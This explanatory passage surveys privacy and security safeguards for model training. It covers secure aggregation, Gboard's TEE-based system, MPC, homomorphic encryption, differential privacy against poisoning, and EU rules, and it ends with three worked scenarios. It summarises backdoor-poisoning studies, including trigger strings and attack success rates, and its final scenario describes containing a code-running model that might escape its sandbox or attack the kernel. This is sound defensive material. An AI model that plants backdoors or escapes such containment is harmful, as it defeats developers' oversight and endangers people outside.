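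The server needs only the sum of the updates, so the hospitals can hide the individual ones. In *secure aggregation*, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 7. A and B agree on the mask 10, A and C on 4, and B and C on 6.

| Hospital | Value | Masks | Sent to the server |
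| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | + 10 + 4 | 17 |
| B | 5 | − 10 + 6 | 1 |
| C | 7 | − 4 − 6 | −3 |

The server adds 17, 1 and −3 and gets 15. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. In practice the arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed number, as a clock does at 12, which makes each masked value equally likely to be any number in the range. The hospitals do this for every parameter, and each pair generates its masks from one short shared secret so it doesn't have to exchange billions of numbers.

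**Dropouts.** If C disconnects before sending anything, the server has 17 + 1 = 18, which still includes the masks meant for C. A and B can reveal those two masks, 4 and 6, and the server subtracts them to get the correct sum, 8. In the standard protocol, which Google researchers published in 2017, each participant gives the others pieces of its secrets in advance, so that a large enough group can remove a missing participant's masks.

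This creates a new danger if C was only slow. When its −3 arrives, the server can add back 4 and 6 and learn that C's value is 7. Each participant therefore also adds a personal mask and gives the others only pieces of the secret used to generate it. The others can reveal a participant's pairwise masks or its personal mask, but never both.

If A and B collude, they can work out C's value without attacking the masks, by subtracting their own values, 3 and 5, from the total of 15. Secure aggregation among three hospitals therefore protects each one only if the other two do not collude. With thousands of participants, an attacker would have to control nearly all of them, or enough to reassemble the others' secrets, to work out one participant's value.

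A dishonest server could invent participants. If A and B were fake, the server could work out C's value from the sum. It could also tell some participants that C dropped out and others that it did not, and so collect both kinds of mask. Participants can prevent these attacks by checking each other's identities and comparing signed lists of who took part.

The server can also tamper with the model it sends out. In 2022, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed that a server could send most participants a model whose gradient is zero for part of the network and send the target a normal one. For that part, the sum of all the updates is then just the target's update. Tampering also makes gradient inversion much stronger. On batches of 300 ImageNet images, the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 12% of the images when the server only observed updates, and 98% when it changed the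 first layer's settings, without needing any sample data. *ARES* (2026) describes another attack on large batches that needs no change to the network's architecture. Clients can sometimes detect altered models if they check for them.

### Why the sum can reveal a record

Even if everyone follows the protocol, the exact sum can give away a record. There are several ways this can happen.

A parameter's update may come from only one participant. Language models store a list of numbers for each token, and in many models an unusual token's numbers get a gradient only from text that contains it. If only hospital C has a letter that mentions a certain rare drug, the three hospitals' values for that drug might be 0, 0 and 7, and the sum is then C's exact value.

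The server can also compare rounds. If C takes part in one round but not the next, and the other values have hardly changed, the difference between 15 and 8 is C's contribution.

The sum of several gradients is the gradient of one larger batch, so gradient inversion can work on it. *MineGrad* (2026) reports recovering two users' text from the combined gradient of their LoRA adapters. Adding more participants makes this harder but does not guarantee protection, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone does not stop membership inference. Preventing that requires adding noise to the sum.

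### Gboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android phones, is one of the largest deployments of federated learning. Its language models suggest the next word and correct typing mistakes, and people type things that they would not want Google to read. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google used to train these models and the system it has since put into production.

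In the older system, phones that were charging and on Wi-Fi trained the model on their own text and sent back updates. Secure aggregation limited what the server could see of each update, and differential privacy limited what the model could reveal. The unit of privacy was everything one device contributed. This is close to one user, though a person with two phones counts as two users.

Gboard uses DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes random batches, but a server cannot choose phones at random when most of them are switched off, in use or not charging. DP-FTRL instead adds noise that is correlated across rounds, so part of it cancels out over the run. Its privacy guarantee depends on how often each device takes part and how many rounds pass between that device's contributions.

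Training a Japanese model on phones took 38 days, with 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each. Of the 35.5 million devices available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. Phones that were often idle had more influence on the model than others. Users also could not check what Google's servers did with the updates.

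The new system moves the training into trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Google's servers:

1. A phone obtains an encryption key from a key server, which itself runs in TEEs.
2. The phone checks that a public log lists the key server's software and an *access policy*. The policy contains the exact program that may process the data.
3. The phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them once.
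4. The key server gives the decryption keys only to TEEs that run the program in the policy.
5. The program trains the model with differential privacy and releases only the protected results.

Anyone can read the program in the log and check how it adds the noise. If a run crashes, the system does not let the program repeat a round whose result it has already released, because averaging two noisy versions of the same result would remove some of the noise and leak information.

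For the Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Because the program has all the uploads before it starts, it can also spread each device's contributions evenly, which reduces how much noise it must add. The table compares two English models after 5,000 rounds.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most times one device contributed | 8 | 3 |
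| Fewest rounds between its contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for the same privacy | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Daly and colleagues state the privacy guarantees as a number ρ, from a variant of the definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy. A standard formula converts it to an ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ))

The ε values below use δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The Spanish model was the first for which Google announced a formal guarantee.

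| Gboard model | ρ | ε | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish, announced in 2022 | 0.81 | 9.4 | – |
| English, older production model | 0.641 | 8.3 | 2 months |
| English, new system | 0.215 | 4.7 | 3 weeks |

Google tested the new English model against the older one on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected the suggestions were about the same in both groups. Google describes the new privacy budget as three times smaller, which is true of ρ, but ε fell by less than half. In the worst case, at ε = 4.7, an observer who starts out undecided about whether a device took part could become 99% confident.

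The new system also changes what "federated" means. Phones now send their text in encrypted form to Google's servers, which store it. Google defends the name with a 2024 definition that depends on who controls the data and what may be done with it, and no longer on where the computation happens. An attacker who broke the new TEEs could see what people typed, whereas a breach of the old server would have exposed model updates. The system runs on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which researchers have broken with physical access to the machines, and Google owns the buildings that house its servers. The decryption keys expire, which limits how long an attacker could use them.

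The largest Gboard model that Google has trained on the new system has 10 million parameters, about a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Larger models may need protected GPUs and faster links between machines.

### Secure multiparty computation

Two other methods hide data from the computers that process it without relying on special hardware. In *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), several parties compute on data that none of them can read. They split each number into random-looking shares. With arithmetic that wraps around at 100, the number 7 could become 38 and 69, since 38 + 69 = 107, which wraps to 7. Someone who sees only one share learns nothing about the 7.

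To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares, wrapping around at 100. Suppose 7 is split into 38 and 69, and 5 into 91 and 14. The first party computes 38 + 91 = 129, which wraps to 29, and the second computes 69 + 14 = 83. Combining these results gives 29 + 83 = 112, which wraps to 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

Multiplication needs communication. The parties use shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab, which someone has prepared in advance. To multiply x and y, they reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and use

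x · y = ab + d · b + e · a + d · e

Each term is now either public or something the parties can compute on their shares. Comparing two numbers takes many more messages, and neural networks need many comparisons and other operations besides addition and multiplication.

One of the largest models fine-tuned this way is RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider a data owner, such as a hospital, and a company that wants to keep its adapter secret. Earlier protocols hid the data but showed the data owner some intermediate results. Xie and colleagues found that the data owner could use these results from one batch of 32 examples to build a copy of the adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. Their protocol therefore hides every step of training.

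Training the adapter on 32 short film reviews for 150 steps took 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes of traffic per party on a fast local network, and 27.7 hours on a slower connection like one between distant offices. The model classified 86.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 86.7% after ordinary training. The protocol assumes that both parties follow the rules and that a third party, which colludes with neither, supplies the random numbers.

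### Homomorphic encryption

With *homomorphic encryption*, one party can do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without being able to decrypt them. In a toy version, the secret key is 1,000, and you encrypt a number by adding a random multiple of the key. So 3 might become 5,003 and 5 might become 2,005. Someone without the key can add these to get 7,008 or multiply them to get 10,031,015. The key's owner divides the result by 1,000 and keeps the remainder, which is 8 for the sum and 15 for the product.

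The toy version is easy to break, so real schemes add a small random error to each encrypted number. The error grows with every multiplication. Before it gets large enough to make the answer wrong, the computer has to run a slow procedure called *bootstrapping*, which reduces the error without decrypting the number.

Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) avoid bootstrapping in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* by splitting the work between a server and the data owner. The server multiplies encrypted data by the public weights of the original model. The data owner decrypts the results, does the remaining operations, trains its own adapter and encrypts the data again for the next layer. They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters and is among the largest models for this method. One training step on 16 tokens took 58 minutes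 on a laptop's graphics processor, or 216 seconds per token. They compared only five encrypted steps with ordinary ones, and the losses nearly matched.

At that speed, the processor would need around 500 years for one pass through 100,000 discharge letters of about 750 tokens each. The work divides well between machines, so a thousand such processors could finish in about six months.

The data owner also has to stay online throughout. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the owner upload encrypted data and leave the rest to the server, but for a much smaller, two-layer model. A batch of 16 examples took 650 seconds on an Nvidia H200, eight times faster than the previous best method on the same hardware. Bootstrapping took about 60% of the time.

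An ordinary training step on so little text should take a tenth of a second or less. The last column uses a tenth of a second, so the true slowdowns are probably larger.

| Method | Model | Time per step | Estimated slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPC (Xie and colleagues) | 355 million parameters, adapter only | 60 seconds | 600 times |
| Homomorphic, owner online (Frery and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters, adapter only | 58 minutes | 35,000 times |
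| Homomorphic, owner offline (Zhang and colleagues) | Two layers, adapter and output layer | 650 seconds | 6,500 times |

The tests in the table used different hardware and amounts of text, so they do not show which method is fastest. All the methods are far slower than a TEE, which added 11% to 48% to training time in the tests on eight-GPU servers. A hospital could use MPC or homomorphic encryption today to train a small classifier, but could hardly use them to train a language model on all its letters.

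### Hiding the inputs and limiting the output

Of the methods in this section, only differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals. The others hide data while the training runs.

| Method | Hides inputs from the party that computes | Limits what the result reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federated averaging | Raw records only; updates may leak them | No |
| Secure aggregation | Individual updates | No |
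| TEE, MPC or homomorphic encryption | Yes, on its own assumptions | No |
| DP-SGD on pooled records | No | Yes |
| Gboard's new system | Yes, if the TEEs hold | Yes |

The protocol by Xie and colleagues hides every intermediate number and then, as intended, gives the company the trained adapter. Its threat model excludes attacks that use only the adapter, so the company could still try to find out whose records the hospital used. DP-SGD limits what the adapter reveals about any one record, but on its own it lets whoever runs the training read all of them.

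Combining secure aggregation with differential privacy can also make the model more accurate. Suppose 10,000 phones each send a number, and the privacy guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the server can see each phone's message, every phone has to add that much noise. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of phones, so the noise in the total is 10 × √10,000 = 1,000. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total, so each phone can add noise of just 0.1, and the noise in the total is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. This gives the same privacy with a hundredth of the noise, but only if enough phones add their share. If half of them drop out or cheat, the noise falls to about 7, so designers have to make each phone's share larger from the start.

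## Combining the safeguards and choosing among them

Secure aggregation and differential privacy (DP) support each other, but some other safeguards conflict, so a developer has to decide which ones matter most.

### Malicious participants under secure aggregation

A server that receives each hospital's update separately can reject one that looks odd, but with secure aggregation it receives only the sum. Suppose hospitals A and B send 3 and 5, and someone who has taken over hospital C's computer sends 700 instead of 7. The total of 708 is suspicious, but the server can't identify which hospital caused it. A smaller change would probably go unnoticed.

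One proposed remedy makes each participant prove that its hidden update is within agreed limits. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, describe a system that does this in three rounds of messages:

1. Each client encrypts its update with a fresh key and splits the key into pieces for a committee of other clients.
2. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length and its largest entry are below the limits.
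3. The server discards any update whose proof fails, and committee members report any piece that doesn't match.
4. The committee adds up the pieces of the remaining keys, which lets the server decrypt the sum of the updates and nothing else.

If the limit in the example were 10, the attacker could send 10 instead of 7, but not 700.

The proofs greatly increase how much each client has to compute and send. For an update of about 16,000 numbers, a client needed about 15 seconds of computation, compared with roughly 0.2 seconds for the steps other than the proofs. It sent 660 kilobytes, about 20 times the size of the plain update at two bytes per number. In simulations with 1,000 clients, one aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, mostly spent waiting for replies. If computation time grows in proportion to the size of the update, each client would need about two and a half hours of computation per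 round for Gboard's 10-million-parameter model. Ma and colleagues explicitly exclude large language models from their work.

The limits also restrict only the size of an update, so an attacker can still send small harmful updates in many rounds. The system assumes that the server follows the protocol. The proof also shows that the participant clipped its update, as DP requires, but not that it added its share of the noise.

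Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that this noise weakens backdoors but can also hide poisoned updates from the server.

### Isolation, security fixes and live data

A cluster with no internet connection can't download security fixes. If staff bring in updates once a week, a fix waits three and a half days on average before anyone can install it. The delay matters most for the software that enforces the sandbox, since a model running code inside it can attack an unpatched kernel without internet access. A developer can reduce the delay by keeping an internal copy of the packages it uses and setting up a faster process for bringing in fixes to the kernel, the hypervisor and the sandbox software.

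Isolation also cuts the workload off from live data, which matters most for agents that must learn to use live services. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then assessed the workloads one by one.

### Logs that expose private records

A detailed provenance record can reveal who is in a dataset. If the HIV clinic publishes a hash of every letter it trained on, anyone with a copy of a patient's letter can hash it and look for a match, however much noise the clinic added during training. Hashes of short records are even less private. A nine-digit patient number has only a billion possible values, and one graphics processor can hash them all in about a second.

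The clinic can instead add a long random value to each letter before hashing it, keep those values secret, and publish only the root of the Merkle tree. An auditor can still check a letter if the clinic supplies that letter's random value. If the clinic used a protocol like Training Witnesses, which lets a verifier ask whether a run used a particular text, it would have to let only an auditor it trusts ask.

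Deleting records is also difficult. The NSA acknowledges that organisations may need to delete older material from the add-only record it recommends, and European law gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases. If the clinic uses random values, it can delete a letter and its random value without changing the log, because nobody can then match the remaining hash to the letter. Deleting the letter does not remove its influence from models already trained on it.

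### Differential privacy as a defence against poisoning

DP limits the influence of any one record, including a poisoned one. With ε = 2 per document and δ = 0, a single poisoned document can make a backdoor at most e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely. Under group privacy, however, the exponent is multiplied by the number of poisoned documents. For the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiment, the limit is e^500, which is too large to be useful. To keep the factor below 10, the developer would need an ε of about 0.009 per document, compared with 2 per sequence for VaultGemma.

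DP-SGD may still stop attacks that this limit allows. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reports that early researchers tried it because the gradients of poisoned examples were larger than those of clean ones and pointed in different directions. Clipping shrinks large gradients. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), retraining an existing model with DP-SGD cut the success of an attack with one poisoned example from 46.58% to 17.81%. When the attacker could use several examples, success fell only from 100% to 61.64%.

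In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune a language model with 3 billion parameters on 67,349 film-review records to classify them as positive or negative. To poison a record, they inserted a rare string as the trigger and changed the label to the one the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the trigger then produced that label. The last column, from separate runs, shows the results with a filter that deletes words that look out of place.

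| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | Word filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

DP-SGD worked well against 67 poisoned records but not at all against 3,367. It reduced accuracy on clean reviews by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 at ε = 1. The filter worked at every level of poisoning and reduced accuracy by about two points, but a trigger made of ordinary words would be harder for it to detect.

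Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to group privacy, which fits its direction but can't explain the protection against 67 records. At ε = 1, the group-privacy limit allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e^67, a 30-digit number. The protection must have come from how clipping and noise affected this particular attack, and an attacker who planned for them might do better.

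This may explain why researchers disagree. Jagielski and Oprea argued that DP itself is no defence against poisoning, and a later analysis cited by Waheed and colleagues credits the benefit to clipping alone. Proofs of resistance exist only on a small scale. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives guarantees against backdoors from DP and tests them on a small image classifier. Developers should therefore treat any resistance to poisoning as a side benefit of DP and still check the data.

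Other combinations are more dependable. Nobody can confirm a differential privacy (DP) guarantee by inspecting the weights, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) can attest that it ran a program that adds the right noise. Provenance records make saved checkpoints more useful by showing which checkpoint came before the poisoned data.

### The safeguards compared

The computing overheads below come from tests on different hardware and tasks, so they give only a rough comparison. The engineering effort figures are estimates of how much specialist work a typical team would need.

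| Safeguard | Adversary | Assumption | Running cost | Engineering cost | Largest scale shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation and monitoring | Intruder, insider, the model itself | No unknown flaw or forgotten route out | Monitoring adds about 20% of the monitored inference | High | OpenAI's frontier training |
| TEE | Cloud operator | Sound chips; nobody tampers with the server | 11% to 48% more training time | Medium | 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on eight GPUs |
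| Lockfiles, signatures, build records | Software supplier | The first copy was good; keys and build service are safe | Minutes of hashing | Low | Routine for public software |
| Data hashes | Anyone who alters data later | The data was sound when hashed | Rejects harmless changes too (62% of surviving images in one dataset) | Low | Six public image datasets |
| Poison filters | Data contributor | Poison looks unusual | About 5% of the clean data | Medium | 19 image-and-text datasets |
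| Backdoor searches | Data contributor, insider | The trigger is a fixed string | Thousands of test prompts | Medium | 70 billion parameters |
| Attested run records | Dishonest trainer | As for a TEE | Under 8% more time on small models | Medium | 2 billion parameters |
| Replay by a committee | Dishonest trainer | Most members are honest | 14.3% more computing | High | 4 billion parameters, 24.9 million of them trained |
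| Zero-knowledge proof | Dishonest trainer | Sound cryptography and software | About 1,000 times as long per step | High | 13 billion parameters, LoRA only |
| DP-SGD | Recipient of the model | Correct code and the right unit of privacy | Lower accuracy, very large batches | Medium | 1 billion parameters from scratch, 13 billion fine-tuned |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Central server | Enough participants do not collude | 38 days for one keyboard model | High | 8.5 million phones |
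| Proofs about hidden updates | Malicious participant | The server follows the protocol | Up to 15 seconds per client per round | High | 1,000 simulated clients, 16,000 numbers each |
| Secure multiparty computation | Parties doing the computing | They do not collude | About 600 times as long | High | 355 million parameters, adapter only |
| Homomorphic encryption | Party doing the computing | The key stays secret | 6,500 to 35,000 times as long | High | 1 billion parameters, adapter only |

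### What official rules ask in December 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and attacks on confidentiality. The article leaves the choice of technique to the makers.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices (National Law Review). The rules apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

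The rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, have applied since 2 August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the 2026 changes did not suspend them. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026.

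These developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its security chapter is "only relevant for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. The measures depend on that goal and, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), include preventing unauthorised network access and protecting unreleased weights. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an example framework based on the code, applies the security measures only to models at least as capable as the best publicly downloadable ones.

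The main guidance on personal data is an opinion that the European Data Protection Board adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The board treats resistance to membership inference and extraction as relevant evidence, along with the use of methods such as DP, but does not specify a value of ε. If a model is not anonymous, data protection law also applies to sharing and using it.

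In March 2025 the US standards agency NIST finalised SP 800-226, voluntary guidelines by Near and Darais for judging DP claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor that promises its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone, which no DP guarantee can deliver. The guidelines arrange the things to check as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. These depend on the levels below, which include whether the algorithm is correct, who can see the raw data and how well the organisation secures it. A hospital buying a "private" model should therefore ask the vendor about all of these, not only ε.

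### A small firm fine-tuning on public text

A firm of ten people wants to fine-tune an open 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 public documents about building regulations. Its most likely problem is a compromised software package, and a poisoned web page is less likely.

The firm uses a lockfile with hashes and waits three days before installing new releases, except for security fixes. This costs almost nothing and would have stopped both package attacks of spring 2026. It downloads the base model in safetensors format and follows the NSA's advice to ask the developer for assurances about the training data. It collects documents only from official sites, hashes and signs the set on arrival, and tests the model on questions stored elsewhere. The training job can reach the firm's storage but not the wider internet, and has no access to publishing passwords.

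The firm decides against a TEE because it would slow training, the data is public, and the weights would cost little to recreate. It also decides against DP, which would make the model less accurate for little benefit, since the regulations are public. It does remove the names of private individuals from planning decisions. Nobody has asked for proof of the training run, so a signed record of the data and settings is enough.

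European rules add little here. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and fine-tuning on 50,000 documents uses far less.

If the firm added customers' emails to the training data, it would then need DP with the customer as the unit of privacy, which typically requires tens of thousands of customers. With only a few hundred, it should leave the emails out.

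### Hospitals training on patient scans

Three hospitals want to train a classifier on chest scans from 60,000 patients and share it with other clinics. They have promised patients that the scans will not leave the hospital that took them, so they choose federated learning.

The three hospitals add secure aggregation because individual updates can leak information. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes such a protocol for recordings of brain activity. The server abandons a round if too few participants respond. Any two of the hospitals could work together to find the third's update, so they also need a contract that forbids this.

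The hospitals use DP because outside clinics will receive the model, and they apply the guarantee to each patient rather than each scan because one patient may have many scans. Starting from a public image model should reduce the loss of accuracy. If the guarantee needs total noise with a standard deviation of σ, each of the three hospitals could add σ/√3 ≈ 0.58σ. But two colluding hospitals could subtract their own noise, leaving only 0.58σ to protect the third hospital's patients. Having each hospital add the full σ is safer, but it raises the total to 1.73σ.

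*Armadillo* tests its proofs with a committee of 512 clients, but the three hospitals choose not to use such proofs because they know each other and can be held to a contract. Instead, each hospital filters its own scans and regularly tests the shared model on scans kept out of training. These checks would reveal crude sabotage but probably not a backdoor. The hospitals also choose not to use multiparty computation or homomorphic encryption because both are far too slow.

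The hospitals should not assume that ε alone makes the model anonymous under European law. They need to attack the model themselves and document the results. If they build it into a medical device that counts as high-risk, Article 15 will apply from August 2028, although the Commission may limit requirements that medical device law already covers.

Pooling encrypted scans in a TEE in one hospital's own building would be the better choice if patients agreed to it. The hospitals could clean the data together and add less noise, though training would be somewhat slower. If DP made the classifier miss too many rare diseases, the hospitals should train without it, keep the model to themselves and protect it as strictly as the scans.

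### A frontier laboratory training agents that run code

A laboratory is training its strongest model by reinforcement learning on tasks that involve writing code and browsing the web. The laboratory has to contain the model and stop well-funded thieves from stealing the weights.

The laboratory runs each of the model's programs in its own microVM, blocks outgoing traffic by default at two separate layers, and replaces the live web with a saved copy. It also monitors every run, stops a job automatically if the model gets online, and checks that each task is solvable so that training does not reward escapes. These measures are costly and they slow research, as OpenAI found, but a model that escapes can harm people outside the company.

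The laboratory protects the weights by encrypting them, requiring several people to approve access, and logging each use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same measures among those the company uses to meet the EU code. A second person reviews every change to shared training code. The laboratory also hashes its data and checkpoints, which takes little compute and lets it return to a clean checkpoint if it finds poisoning.

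The developer doesn't use differential privacy for pretraining, because the largest model trained that way has a billion parameters and performs like models from years earlier. It may still use differential privacy when fine-tuning on users' conversations. It doesn't use zero-knowledge proofs either, because they would take years to generate for a run of this length. It doesn't use trusted execution environments for training because it owns its machines and because the published tests cover only single servers with eight GPUs.

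If the laboratory rented its machines from a company it did not fully trust, it would have to reconsider TEEs and test them at a much larger scale. If the training tasks were only mathematics problems whose answers a simple program could check, the model would not need to run code or access the web. The laboratory could then do without the microVMs and the saved web, and put more effort into preventing theft.
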